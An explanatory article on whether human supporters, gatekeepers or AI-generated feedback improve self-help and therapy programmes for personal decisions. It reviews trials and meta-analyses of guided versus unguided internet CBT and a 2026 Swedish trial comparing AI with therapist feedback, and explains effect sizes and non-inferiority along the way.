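# Human involvement and automation in support for personal decisions

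## What can a person do in a process that software could run alone?

Support for personal decisions is the help people get with their health, money, work and relationships, such as therapy, coaching, medical and financial advice, or a long talk about a hard choice. For most of history, this help came from other people or from books. Software can now do much of this work, so organisations that offer support have to choose where, if anywhere, to keep people in the process. People are usually the main expense, so the choice affects how many clients get help at all. It is harder to predict what clients lose when people are removed, and researchers have been running experiments on this for more than thirty years.

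### Early systems

The question predates language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Between 1964 and 1966, Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote a conversation program called ELIZA. In *ELIZA* (1966), Weizenbaum explained that the program looked for a keyword in each typed sentence, split the sentence by a rule attached to that keyword, and reassembled the pieces as a reply. It could answer "I am" followed by any words with "How long have you been" followed by the same words, whatever they meant. Weizenbaum chose the psychiatric interview as the setting because a psychiatrist can answer a story about a boat trip with "Tell me about boats" and the patient will assume the request has a purpose, not that the psychiatrist has never heard of boats. In his view, typists themselves supplied the sense of being understood, and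 it was useful to them whether or not it was true. People wanted privacy while they confided in the program, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot*.

Weizenbaum did not build ELIZA to treat anyone, but others designed systems for clients. In *Exploratory Study of Information-Processing Procedures and Computer-Based Technology in Vocational Counseling* (1967), Cogswell, Estavan and colleagues designed a careers system that would automatically alert the human counsellor in critical situations. In *An investigation of computer-assisted cognitive-behavior therapy in the treatment of depression* (1982), Selmi, Klein and colleagues wrote a program for cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a structured treatment that teaches people to test unhelpful thoughts and change habits. They did so because of a shortage of professionals. A course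 of CBT for depression typically took 8 to 20 hours of a clinician's time, according to *Computer-Assisted Cognitive Therapy for Depression*.

In a later trial, described in Psychiatric News' *Computer-Assisted CBT for Depression Found Equivalent to Standard CBT* (2017), patients who combined a computer programme with fewer therapist visits recovered about as often over 16 weeks as patients in standard therapy. The first clinical trial of a therapy chatbot using generative AI, which composes its replies instead of choosing from a script, came in 2025 and had 106 participants, according to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025).

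### Where a person can stand

Nadia, an invented example, is 41 and handles claims for an insurance company. A smaller firm has offered her a job at lower pay, she is sleeping badly, and she cannot decide whether to leave. Her union gives members a programme that collects details of their savings, pension and reasons for leaving, teaches a way of weighing the options, and drafts a plan. The programme can run without staff, but the union could still involve a person at five points.

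- A careers counsellor could deliver the help: hear the whole story, ask the questions and give the advice, with the software as a notebook at most.
- A supporter helps someone use a programme, by messages, calls or feedback, without delivering the whole treatment. Nadia's supporter might ring on Thursdays to ask how the budget exercise went. With a supporter the programme is "guided"; the same programme without one is "unguided".
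- A gatekeeper must approve what the software produces before it reaches the user. Here a pensions specialist would read the draft plan before Nadia saw it.
- If Nadia typed that she saw no way forward, or pressed a button asking for a person, a backstop would step in. Otherwise the backstop does nothing.
- Suppose the plan got a pension date wrong and she resigned a month too early. Accountability means that she can ask someone to explain the decision, and that this person has the power to change it and bears consequences for it.

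One employee can fill several of these roles, and the roles overlap in practice. Sampson's *Ethical Delivery of Computer-Assisted Career Guidance Services* (1997) compared supported with stand-alone use of careers software. It also proposed that staff first screen people to check that the software suits their needs and then orient them to it, so almost all of this support comes before the programme starts.

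A supporter's contribution can look trivial, such as a phone call about homework. Mohr, Cuijpers and Lehman (2011) proposed in *Supportive Accountability* that it might matter because people use a programme more when they expect to explain themselves to a coach they regard as trustworthy, well-meaning and expert. Here Nadia answers to the coach, rather than the other way round. Mohr and colleagues also thought the mechanism was fragile, because clients who feel that the coach is controlling them may do less.

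Accuracy is only one reason for putting someone in the process. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) listed nine reasons why a law might require a person in an automated decision, including correcting errors, protecting the dignity of the person affected, giving reasons, taking the blame, slowing things down and preserving jobs. Nadia might want half an hour with a counsellor who adds no information, because she wants someone to hear her out or because the appointment keeps her from resigning on a bad day. A gatekeeper who never catches an error could still be worth having for one of the other reasons.

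Crootof and colleagues also warned against dividing the work by a list of what people do well and what machines do well. Once a person joins an automated process, their job changes, often into something people do badly, such as staying alert while a mostly reliable system runs. For example, a pensions specialist who reads two hundred sound plans a week has a different job from one who writes twenty.

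Nadia is also a human in the process. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) sorts AI agents, which are software that takes actions for a user, by the role they leave to the user. As an operator, Nadia would make the plan herself and call up salary figures when she wanted them. A collaborator shares the work with the software and can take over any piece of it. A consultant comments and states preferences while the software plans. An approver consents to particular steps, such as sending the resignation letter, and an observer watches. Feng and colleagues argue that developers choose among these levels, and that the choice need not follow from the software's ability, since a very capable agent can still ask before every step. Removing the staff therefore does not settle how much Nadia has to do, and it may leave her as the only person who could notice the wrong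 pension date.

### What a person might change

"Does a human help?" has at least seven answers, one for each thing that a study could measure.

| Outcome | What it would mean for Nadia |
|---|---|
| Uptake: the share of people offered help who start using it | She opens the programme |
| Adherence: how much of a programme or plan people complete | She finishes the budget exercise and the later sessions |
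| Symptoms or goals | She sleeps better, or reaches a decision by the date she set |
| Advice-taking: how far a person moves a decision towards the advice received | The plan favours staying until spring, and she leans that way |
| Correctness | The pension figures are right and the plan fits her facts |
| Well-being | A year later she is more content with her life |
| Redress | Someone finds the mistake and makes good the loss |

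A gain at one level of the table does not necessarily lead to a gain at the next. Mohr and colleagues distinguished at the outset between using a programme and doing what it recommends, and noted that a goal of three log-ins a week may produce three perfunctory log-ins. *Enhancing Engagement, Practice Integration, and Skill Learning in Mobile Technology–Delivered Interventions* (Conley, DeLorenzo and colleagues, 2025) found that depressed students who attended one 90-minute group meeting with staff then used a meditation app more, and reported learning more from it, than students who simply received access. Those are gains in adherence and learning, and any gain in mood has to be measured separately.

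Even two kinds of symptom can respond differently. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* pooled trials of CBT chatbots and found that depression fell modestly relative to the comparison groups (an effect size of 0.40, on a scale explained below), while anxiety barely changed (0.03).

How often people follow advice can differ from how much they benefit from it, even when the advice comes from a coin toss. In the experiment reported in *Heads or Tails* (Levitt, 2016), people who could not make up their minds tossed a virtual coin on a website. Of 22,511 usable tosses, 2,186 were about quitting a job. On important questions like this, about 56% of those who answered the follow-up survey had followed the coin toss, compared with the 50% expected by chance. On minor questions, such as whether to go on a diet, more than 67% had. Making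 a change on a minor question had no measurable effect on happiness, but on important questions, people who made a change because of the coin toss were happier six months later.

If a human adviser persuades an extra 20 people in every 100 to follow a plan, and following it raises their well-being by 1 point on average, the average gain across the whole group is 0.2 points. If the plan has no effect, the group gains nothing, and if the plan is wrong, persuading more people to follow it does harm.

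### Reading a comparison

Levitt's study also shows why researchers assign people to groups at random. People who made an important change reported about one point more happiness, on a ten-point scale, than people who did not. But they were also younger, less often married and on lower incomes, and no survey records every such difference. Assigning people by coin toss made the heads and tails groups alike on average at the start. Similarly, clients who accept a weekly call from a supporter may have been more motivated from the start, so comparing them with clients who refuse could overstate the supporter's effect. Even with random assignment, the groups may no longer be comparable if people drop out, and Levitt had far fewer completed surveys at six months (8,159) than at two (13,935).

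It also matters what the comparison group received. A waitlist group receives the help only after the study ends. Comparing a programme with a waitlist can show that it beats waiting, but the gain may come from attention, hope or having something to do each evening. An active comparison group gets something in the meantime, such as a book, usual care or a different programme, so beating it is usually a harder test. In *Efficacy, User Engagement, and Acceptability of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Oriented Psychological Chatbots*, the effect of chatbots on anxiety was 0.28 against passive groups and 0.18 against active ones, but the difference could be due to chance.

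Pooled figures often mix comparisons with no support and comparisons with another kind of support. *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions* summarises an analysis of 18 chatbot trials, in which the comparison groups were put on waitlists in five trials, given books in four, given usual care in two and given no treatment in two. The analysis likened the chatbots' effect on depression to that of face-to-face therapy, but none of the listed comparison groups received such therapy unless usual care included it. In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) made both kinds of comparison in one trial by giving 185 adults a therapy chatbot, ordinary ChatGPT or assessments only. This design can separate the benefit of talking to any chatbot from the benefit of talking to one built for therapy.

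Effect size puts results from different questionnaires on one scale. It is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the spread of scores within the groups (the standard deviation), and is usually written d. A similar measure, g, corrects for small samples. Suppose a trial of Nadia's programme measures low mood from 0 to 27, with higher scores worse. The waitlist group ends with an average of 14, the group with a counsellor ends with an average of 11, and the standard deviation is 6. Then d = (14 − 11) / 6 = 0.5. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average client with a counsellor ends up better off than about 69% of the waitlist group. Many papers would write this effect as −0.5 because symptoms went down.

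A third group in this example uses the software alone and ends at 11.5, half a point worse than the counsellor's clients. A finding of "no significant difference" would not establish that the software is as good, because a small trial can miss a real difference. Non-inferiority is a stricter finding. It means that one option is not worse than another by more than a margin fixed beforehand, which in this example is 2 points.

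With 192 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval around the half-point gap runs from the software being 0.7 points better to 1.7 points worse. The whole interval lies inside the margin, so the software is non-inferior. With 44 people in each group and the same averages, the interval runs from 2 points better to 3 points worse. The difference is not significant in either trial, but the counsellor's whole advantage over the waitlist was 3 points, so the smaller trial does not rule out that the software had no effect.

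*Computer-administered cognitive-behavioral therapy for depression* compared Selmi's program with a therapist and a waitlist. Both treatments did better than the waitlist, and the trial found no difference between them at the end or two months later. *Computer-Assisted Cognitive Therapy for Depression* later reported this as a finding that the program was as effective as standard therapy. That may be true, but failing to find a difference is weaker evidence than showing that any difference is smaller than a stated margin. The trial gives stronger evidence that both treatments work better than waiting.

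### Why "human versus AI" is rarely one comparison

A trial that compares a chatbot with a therapist usually changes much more than who is helping. ConsultantLive's *Conversational AI for Anxiety Matches Group Therapy Outcomes, With Anat Shoshani, PhD* describes a randomised trial of 995 distressed university students in which a conversational AI programme reduced anxiety by 2.17 points more than group therapy and by 2.15 points more than a waitlist. The two figures are almost equal, so for anxiety, at least, the AI did better than a human treatment that worked no better than waiting. The therapy was also face to face, as ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026) notes. A group meets at a fixed hour and shares its time among its members, while a student can open an app alone at midnight. Presumably everyone also knew which kind of help they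 were getting. Any of these differences could account for part of the gap.

*Comparison of an AI Chatbot With a Nurse Hotline* reports a pilot trial in Hong Kong in which the two groups had both a different helper and a different channel, so either could explain a difference in results. All 62 people in the chatbot group completed both questionnaires, but only 41 of the 62 in the hotline group did, which weakens the benefit of random assignment.

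The "AI" condition in a comparison may also involve people. Of the generative chatbot studies in *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools*, 18 included some human support, such as a clinician or a supervising teacher, and eight used the chatbot alone.

A cleaner design gives everyone the same software and varies only the person. Researchers usually test supporters this way, and results so far are mixed. Werntz and Amado, in *Providing Human Support for the Use of Digital Mental Health Interventions*, counted 45 pooled comparisons, of which 22 favoured human support and 4 favoured going without it. Conley and colleagues used a version of this design in which one group got only an app, a second also got a staff meeting, and a third got the app, the meeting and a small peer group. Even this did not isolate the person's contribution, because the meeting included ninety minutes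 of explanation, help with activating accounts and a prompt to set goals, and the experiment could not show which of these things the students needed from a person.

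## Does a human supporter make a self-help programme work better?

A human supporter usually makes a self-help programme work better, but not by much. In trials that vary only whether people have a supporter, those who have one complete more of the programme and finish slightly better off. For depression, the extra improvement in symptoms is largest among people who start out most depressed, and it disappears by six months after the start. Most of this research is on CBT delivered over the internet.

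### What happens each week

Käll, Olsson Lynch and colleagues (2023), in *Scheduled Support Versus Support on Demand in Internet-Delivered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy*, set out a typical course. It treats social anxiety disorder, an intense and lasting fear of being judged by others, in nine weekly modules that come to 188 pages. A man who dreads speaking in meetings would go through it like this:

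1. In weeks 1 and 2 he reads how anxiety works and ranks the situations he fears from mildest to worst. He then draws a model of his own anxiety (what he thinks, where his attention goes, what he does to feel safe) and starts a record of his thoughts.
2. In weeks 3 and 4 he looks for distortions in those thoughts and tests them. He might ask one question in a meeting and note whether anyone actually stares.
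3. In weeks 5 to 7 he works his way up the ranked list. He practises turning his attention outward and giving up his safety habits, such as rehearsing every sentence before he says it.
4. Week 8 covers social skills, and in week 9 he writes a plan for setbacks.

Each module ends with a quiz and a short written summary, and the next one opens only when he has finished the exercises.

The programme teaches him, and his supporter sends an introductory message, reads his exercises and summary, and replies on the same day each week, when the next module opens. In a Swedish trial of a ten-week programme, therapists sent each client an average of 16 messages of about 240 words each (Maroti, Ljungdahl and colleagues, 2026, *Guided versus unguided internet-administered emotional awareness and expression therapy (I-EAET)*). They encouraged people, commented on their homework and told them that difficulties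 were normal. In a Dutch trial, supporters spent about 30 minutes on feedback for each session (Koelen, Klein and colleagues, 2024, *Web-Based, Human-Guided, or Computer-Guided Transdiagnostic Cognitive Behavioral Therapy in University Students*). Over seven sessions, that is three and a half hours, less than half the time a clinician typically spends on a course of CBT.

### How much the supporter adds in depression

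In 2021 Karyotaki, Efthimiou and colleagues, in *Internet-Based Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Depression*, pooled individual records from 9,751 people in 39 trials and analysed 8,107 of them. They measured depression on the PHQ-9, a nine-question scale with each question scored from 0 to 3, for a total of 0 to 27. At the end of treatment, people with a supporter scored 0.8 points lower than people who had used a programme alone (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 1.4), a difference of less than one step on one question. Final scores had a standard deviation of 5 to 6 points, so the difference is about 0.15 standard deviations (d), and the average person with a supporter did better than roughly 56% of those without.

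Only five of the trials compared guided and unguided programmes directly. The rest compared one or the other with a waitlist or usual care, and a network meta-analysis combines both kinds of evidence. If guided programmes beat waiting by 3.3 points and unguided programmes beat it by 2.5, the difference of 0.8 is an estimate of what a direct comparison would find. The direct comparisons alone gave a difference of 0.6 points, with an interval that included zero.

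The supporter's share of the benefit depends on what the programme is compared with. Compared with waiting, the programme alone produced about three quarters of the gain achieved with a supporter. Compared with usual care, the programme was 0.9 points better alone and 1.7 points better with a supporter, so the supporter nearly doubled a small benefit.

Karyotaki and colleagues also found that scores fell by at least half in 48% of people with a supporter and 37% of people without one. If the supporter caused the whole difference, giving supporters to about nine people would lead to one more of them improving that much. This may overstate the effect, since most trials tested the programme only with a supporter or only without one.

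The difference between guided and unguided programmes was 0.1 points six months after entry to the trials and zero at twelve. The guided programmes' advantage over usual care shrank from 1.7 points to 1.1 and then 0.5, while that of the unguided programmes went from 0.9 to 1.0 to 0.6. So the guided group seems to have lost its extra gain, rather than the unguided group catching up. Only eight trials contributed to each follow-up, so this pattern is uncertain. Someone who is badly depressed still benefits from feeling better sooner, but a service that pays for supporters should not count on a difference a year later.

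Of the characteristics that the analysts could examine, severity at the start mattered most. They used their model to predict results for four invented patients:

| Starting score | Patient | Extra gain from a supporter, in points (95% interval) | Gain from the programme alone over usual care |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 (severe) | Woman, 35, single, unemployed | 2.2 (0.8 to 3.6) | 1.1 |
| 14 (moderate) | Woman, 41, single, employed | 0.9 (0.1 to 1.7) | 0.9 |
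| 10 (moderate) | Man, 55, with a partner, employed | 0.2 (−0.7 to 1.2) | 1.1 |
| 8 (mild) | Man, 65, with a partner, not in standard employment | −0.2 (−1.5 to 1.1) | 1.2 |

The second patient could be Nadia, if her low mood reached that score and she lived alone. The programme alone keeps an advantage of about one point over usual care for all four patients, while the benefit a supporter adds grows from nothing to about two points. Karyotaki and colleagues concluded that services could offer unguided programmes widely to people with mild symptoms and keep supporters for people with moderate or severe depression. This seems sensible, although the intervals for mild cases are wide enough that a supporter could still give a useful benefit. The data also left out information a clinician would ask for, such as earlier episodes and other illnesses.

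The rule may not apply to other problems. For anxiety, Werntz and Amado found mostly non-significant differences between supported and unsupported programmes. *Efficacy of a brief online intervention in reducing excessive worry* reports a trial of guided and unguided versions of a programme. Both reduced anxiety much more than a waitlist did, but only the guided version also brought reliable improvements in sleep and mood.

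### Does the supporter have to be a person?

Programmes described as "unguided" often include some support. Karyotaki and colleagues' definition allowed technical help and automated messages, which may already do part of a supporter's job. Koelen and colleagues' *Man vs. machine* (2022) pooled 31 trials, with 6,215 people, that directly compared different kinds of guidance. Human guidance reduced symptoms slightly more than technological guidance did (g = 0.11), so the average person with a human supporter does better than about 54% of people with automated support. The effect on adherence was larger, at 0.26 to 0.29.

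Supporters with higher qualifications did not get better results. Conley and colleagues cite similar evidence that peer coaching improves engagement as much as coaching by licensed clinicians. If that holds, a service can train lay supporters and reserve its clinicians for people who need more than feedback on homework.

The most consistent finding in this literature is that human support increases adherence. In *Impact of guidance on intervention adherence in computerised interventions* (Psychological Medicine, 2021), Musiat, Johnson and colleagues pooled 22 studies and found that guidance increased the amount people completed by 0.29 standard deviations. Rates of full completion were 12 percentage points higher on average (for example, 52% instead of 40%). In Karyotaki and colleagues' data, people with a supporter completed 76% of their programme on average, compared with 54% for people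 without one.

However, people who complete more sessions do not always improve more. Koelen and colleagues (2024) assigned 801 students with anxiety or depression to a programme with human feedback, the same programme with automated encouragement, or usual care. Students in both programme groups received reminders if they stopped, and the researchers did not tell them which version they had. Those with human feedback completed more sessions, but depression and anxiety improved in all three groups, at rates that did not differ significantly over the treatment period. Both programmes did marginally better than usual care over six months. The counsellors' replies arrived an average of 3.9 days after a student finished a session, which may have made them less useful.

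All the students in that trial had also spoken to a person in a diagnostic telephone interview before it began. Krieger, Bur and colleagues (2023) examined whether such early contact matters in *Human contact in internet-based interventions for depression*. They sorted programmes from 56 trials into four levels: no human contact, contact beforehand, contact during the programme, or both. Compared with control groups, programmes with no contact had an effect of 0.22 and those with both kinds had an effect of 0.57, with each step up adding about 0.11. Only the highest level was reliably better than no contact.

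These are comparisons between trials, though, and the programmes with more contact may have been better in other ways. Krieger and colleagues also judged that 44 of the 56 trials had at least some risk of bias. They cite one experiment that varied the interview and the guidance separately. Guidance helped, the interview had no effect on its own, and people who had an interview and then no guidance did worst. But *The effectiveness of self-guided interventions in adults with depressive symptoms*, which pooled trials of self-guided programmes, found larger effects where a person had screened the participants first. The experiment deserves more weight here because it changed one thing at a time. Still, if early contact does help, many trials of "unguided" programmes have understated the difference between some human contact and none.

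### Why a small average can come with more responders

Maroti and colleagues tested therapist guidance with 154 people who had lasting physical symptoms, such as pain or fatigue, that doctors could not fully explain. The programme taught people to notice and express feelings they had avoided, which is a different approach from CBT. Clinicians consider the relationship with the therapist especially important in this kind of therapy. Half the participants received weekly feedback from a therapist, and the other half received only technical help.

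On a 30-point scale of physical symptoms, the guided group improved by 1.96 points and the unguided group by 1.00. This difference in favour of guidance (effect size −0.21) was not statistically significant. Yet 47.2% of the guided group and 29.6% of the unguided group improved by at least 3 points, the smallest change that patients are likely to notice.

These two results are compatible. Suppose that improvements follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4 points, and that they average 1 point without a therapist and 2 points with one. Then 31% of the first group and 40% of the second will pass the 3-point mark. That is nine extra responders in every hundred, even if the therapist helps everyone by the same one point. A higher share of responders is therefore not evidence that guidance helps some people a lot and others not at all.

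Maroti and colleagues found a larger gap than nine in a hundred, and some of it is probably luck. It comes from the 107 people who completed the measures before and after treatment. The p-value of .048 is from a one-sided test, which counts only differences in favour of guidance, and a two-sided test would not have reached the usual .05 threshold. Ten weeks later there was little difference in response rates. The researchers had also planned the trial to detect an effect of 0.46, so it was too small to settle whether an effect of 0.21 is real. Still, the estimate is close to the pooled results for CBT, even though everyone in the trial had already had two video interviews, one about emotions and stress.

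### Cheaper forms of support

Supporters spend much of their time writing to people who may not need it. With support on demand, supporters write only when a client asks for help. Käll and colleagues compared this with weekly scheduled feedback for 99 people with social anxiety. They had expected support on demand to do worse, but the difference was almost zero (d = 0.02).

However, the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.37 to 0.43, so either arrangement could still have a moderate advantage. The researchers also ran the trial in 2009 but did not publish it for 14 years. Other evidence on symptoms is similar. *Man vs. machine* found that regular guidance beat optional guidance only on adherence (g = 0.35). Käll and colleagues cite trials in routine care and in chronic pain that found no significant difference in results, and one in generalised anxiety in which clients rated scheduled support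 more positively. A service short of staff could reasonably offer support on demand, though some people will do less of the programme.

Supporters can also save time by contacting only the people who stop using a programme. Doctors in Germany have been able to prescribe health apps since 2019, and *Support Strategies to Enhance Adherence to a Prescription Digital Therapeutic* (Dieter, Haschke and colleagues, 2026) analyses records from one of them, a 12-week programme of exercise and psychological training for erectile dysfunction. The provider rotated the type of support according to the week in which men enrolled. Of the 470 men, 180 received no extra support. After seven days without activity, 140 received an automated text message and 150 received a telephone call. The callers were technical staff trained in motivational interviewing, a way of talking that draws out a person's own reasons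 to change. They tried to agree with each man on one activity to do within 48 hours.

Men without extra support were active in 5.8 of the 12 weeks, compared with 6.8 weeks for the text group and 6.6 for the call group. Only the text group's difference was statistically significant, and it was no longer significant once the researchers adjusted for age, weight, smoking and medication. Men in both support groups were more likely to come back at least once after a lapse. In the call group, 49% of men said they wanted to continue the therapy, compared with 38% without support and 36% with texts. But only 32% of the call group did continue, which was not significantly more than the 26% without support. This may be because men usually had to see a doctor again to continue.

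The groups did not differ in erectile function, but only 27% of the men completed the follow-up questionnaire. Assignment by week is also weaker than individual randomisation, because other things may have changed from week to week. Still, texts did as well as calls at getting men to use the app again, so this study gives a provider little reason to pay for calls for that purpose.

### Why answering to someone might sustain effort

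The main theory of what a supporter contributes is supportive accountability, the idea that, under certain conditions, people do more when they expect to explain themselves to a coach they trust. Mohr and colleagues derived it from research on workplaces, motivation and online communication, and described it as a best guess that clinical studies had not yet tested.

The client and the coach should agree at the start on what the client will do and why. People who learn only afterwards that they must explain themselves tend to put their effort into excuses. The coach should ask about the process, such as whether the client did an exercise, rather than the outcome, such as whether the client feels better. Clients have much more control over the process, and accountability for outcomes tends to lower adherence and increase distress. The coach should also give the client something in return, such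 as time, attention and help with problems, and should call when promised.

If Nadia's supporter follows this advice, the two of them agree in the first week that the Thursday call will cover the budget exercise and anything that interfered with it. The supporter does not ask whether she has decided about the job.

Mohr and colleagues also expected the same conversations to do harm in some circumstances. Clients can feel controlled when a coach monitors them without explaining why, and support can go on too long. Someone who is struggling may welcome a weekly call, but once they are working steadily, they may take it as a sign that the coach doubts them. People with strong motivation of their own may not need a coach.

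Some of the trial results fit this theory well. Supporters affect adherence more than symptoms, and the theory is about adherence. Optional support requires little of the client and produces lower adherence than regular support. Käll and colleagues' trial found no difference, but this also fits. Clients with support on demand had no supporter of their own, but they still had to email a summary of each module to the clinicians, who monitored their activity. The German callers, by contrast, contacted the men only after a lapse and had no established relationship with them, so on this theory their calls should have little advantage over a text.

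In *Improving adherence to an online intervention for low mood*, Amarti, Ciharova and colleagues (2025) gave 106 adults a short programme with a virtual coach, personalised messages or neither. Those who received the automated encouragement did not read more of the programme than those who did not. Most participants had mild symptoms and already wanted to work on their mood, and this motivation may explain the result. The trial was a small pilot and had no human supporter for comparison.

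Other results fit the theory less well. *Does Brief Telephone Support Improve Engagement With a Web-Based Weight Management Intervention?* describes a trial that based its coaching on the theory and asked participants how accountable they felt. People with a coach did not feel significantly more accountable than people without one. Many participants had dropped out, so the trial could have missed a difference. But both groups felt fairly accountable, possibly because the website had them record their progress each week and responded to it. If so, people may not need a human supporter to feel accountable.

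The adherence results also have simpler explanations. In Maroti and colleagues' trial, people with a therapist had to submit their homework before they could go on, while the others got a new module every week whether or not they submitted it. That rule could increase how much homework people submit even without a relationship with a therapist. A supporter may also help by clearing up misunderstandings rather than by holding people accountable.

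There is little direct evidence that too much support does harm. In interviews after Maroti and colleagues' trial, people with a therapist said the guidance was motivating and supportive. People without one often said that working alone had encouraged independence and self-reflection, though some had felt isolated. This suggests that support has a drawback for some people, but it does not show that they would have done less with a therapist.

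Even if the theory is right about adherence, the link between adherence and health looks weak in some of these studies. The Dutch students with human feedback did more sessions but didn't improve more. Among the German men who answered the follow-up questionnaire, the number of active weeks was almost uncorrelated with improvement in erectile function (r = 0.02). In other studies, people who complete more of a programme do improve more, but perhaps partly because people who start to feel better are more willing to carry on.

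## Can software take the supporter's place?

Software can now write the weekly feedback that supporters give, and in the most careful test so far, people improved about as much with AI replies as with a therapist's. But another group in the same trial worked through the programme with no feedback and did just as well. The result is hard to count as a success for AI, because there may have been little for either kind of feedback to add.

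According to *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder* (Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring, 2026), a therapist spends about 20 minutes per client per week replying to them. Older automated support consisted mostly of reminders and general encouragement. Even so, the Dutch trial of 2024 found no significant difference between human feedback and automated encouragement, and across 31 trials human guidance outperformed technological guidance by only 0.11 standard deviations. A language model can also comment on what the client wrote, so it might close that gap.

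### Separating the writer from the label

Hlynsson and colleagues recruited 263 adults with social anxiety disorder in Sweden between August 2025 and April 2026. Everyone except the waitlist group worked through a nine-week CBT programme, on the same topics as the course described earlier for the man who dreads speaking in meetings. A computer assigned each person at random to one of six groups of 43 to 45 people:

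1. AI feedback, and the researchers said so.
2. AI feedback, but the researchers said that a therapist was writing it.
3. Therapist feedback, and the researchers said so.
4. Therapist feedback, but the researchers said that an AI was writing it.
5. The programme with no feedback.
6. A waitlist, whose members could start the programme nine weeks later.

Thirteen therapists, ten of them psychology students in their last semester of clinical training, wrote the human replies. They did not know what the researchers had told each client. OpenAI models drafted the AI replies. According to the trial's plan on a public registry, ISRCTN's *Can artificial intelligence provide effective feedback in online therapy for social anxiety?* (2026), the system drew on the text of the current module, the client's weekly scores, and the client's earlier homework and messages. Clients got one or two replies a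 week, each about 200 to 350 words long. A licensed psychologist read every AI draft before it went out and changed none of them.

The researchers misled people because expectations can alter how well a treatment works. Hlynsson and colleagues cite an experiment in which people with social anxiety all took the same antidepressant, but some believed it was a placebo. Their response rate was less than a third of that of people who knew what they were taking. If clients with AI replies did worse in an ordinary trial, nobody could tell whether the replies were worse or the clients had expected less. Varying the two factors independently separates these explanations, and the last two groups show whether the feedback, or the programme itself, has any effect. Participants had agreed beforehand that the researchers might mislead them, and about one in five took up the option of asking for the truth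 afterwards.

Each pattern of results would have had a different meaning:

| Possible result | What it would have meant |
|---|---|
| People with therapist replies do better, whatever they believe | Therapists write more useful replies |
| People who believe a therapist is writing do better, whoever writes | Belief matters, so a service that openly switches to AI loses some of the benefit |
| Only people who have a therapist and know it do better | The benefit requires both a real therapist and the client's belief in one |
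| All four feedback groups do equally well, and better than the programme alone | Feedback helps, and AI can supply it |
| All four feedback groups do equally well, but no better than the programme alone | Feedback adds little here, so the trial cannot show who gives it better |
| The waitlist does as well as everyone else | The programme does not work |

### How social anxiety changed

The results were closest to the fifth row. The researchers measured social anxiety on the Social Phobia Inventory (SPIN), a questionnaire scored from 0 to 68, where higher scores mean worse anxiety. The starting averages include everyone in the group, but the final averages include only people who answered the final questionnaire.

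| Group | People assigned | Answered at the end | Average at the start | Average at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waitlist | 43 | 37 | 42.7 | 40.0 |
| Programme alone | 44 | 20 | 39.5 | 24.4 |
| Programme with AI feedback | 88 | 48 | 39.9 | 28.2 |
| Programme with therapist feedback | 88 | 48 | 40.4 | 24.2 |

Stockholm University's press release *AI or human?* (2026) gives a final score of about 26 points for the therapists' clients. The journal article's figure of 24.2 is probably correct, since it fits the article's average of 26.2 for all the feedback groups together.

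Hlynsson and colleagues relied mainly on a statistical model that uses every weekly score, including those of people who later dropped out. In this model, the therapists' clients did better than the AI's clients by an estimated 1.15 points, or about 0.10 standard deviations, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The gap was four points when only the people who stayed to the end were compared. Depression, general anxiety and unwanted effects of treatment also did not differ measurably between AI and therapist feedback.

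The programme clearly worked. People who received it in any form ended 13.6 points below the waitlist, a very large effect (d = 1.23). Dropout may have inflated the effect somewhat, since only 53% of people in treatment answered the final questionnaire, compared with 86% of the waitlist. People whose treatment wasn't helping may have stopped answering.

The group without feedback did slightly better than the four feedback groups, by an adjusted 0.96 points. The confidence interval ran from 6.6 points in favour of working alone to 4.7 points in favour of feedback. The researchers planned the trial expecting feedback to help by 0.46 standard deviations, about 5 points on this scale. The result just about rules out a benefit that large, but not one of 0.15 standard deviations (under 2 points), which is what human supporters add in pooled trials for depression.

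The comparison is also shaky because only 20 of the 44 people who worked alone answered at the end. Anyone who finishes nine weeks of exposure exercises with nobody replying is probably quite determined, so those 20 may have done better than the other 24. The model partly adjusts for this by using weekly scores, but the adjustment works only if the earlier scores capture whatever made people leave.

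*Effect of AI-Based Natural Language Feedback on Engagement and Clinical Outcomes* (So, Sekizawa and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-arm trial that added AI feedback to a programme for depression. People in Japan used the programme entirely on their own, so there was no supporter to replace. Hlynsson and colleagues cite the trial as a sign that AI support can raise both engagement and improvement, while So and colleagues concluded that the method has potential but that its long-term benefits need more research. The trial is evidence against the idea that feedback from software adds nothing, but the Stockholm result and the small pilot in which a virtual coach failed to get people to read more of a programme support that idea. Depression and social anxiety may also differ, because someone who is depressed may need encouragement to begin an exercise, while the exercises for social anxiety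 already send people out to deal with others.

### Is AI feedback as good as a therapist's?

The Stockholm trial did not establish that AI is non-inferior to a human supporter. The margin for this was 0.30 standard deviations, or 3.32 points. The confidence interval for the difference ran from AI being 3.62 points better to 5.91 points worse, so AI could be worse by more than the margin.

The trial had little chance of giving a clearer answer. Its confidence interval extended almost 4.8 points on either side of the estimate, which is more than the margin, so the trial would have failed to show non-inferiority even if the AI and therapist groups had come out exactly equal. To show it, the AI group would have had to do at least 1.4 points better than the therapists' group. The trial stopped at 263 participants instead of the planned 480, but even with 480 and the same dropout and spread of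 scores, the interval would have extended about 3.5 points each way, still slightly more than the margin.

The margin of 0.30 was also generous. A margin is useful only if it is smaller than the effect being tested, and in this field the effect is small. If a supporter adds as little for social anxiety as for depression, feedback that did nothing would still fall within 0.30 of a therapist's. Even if feedback had the benefit of 0.46 that the researchers expected, an AI could lose about two thirds of it and still pass.

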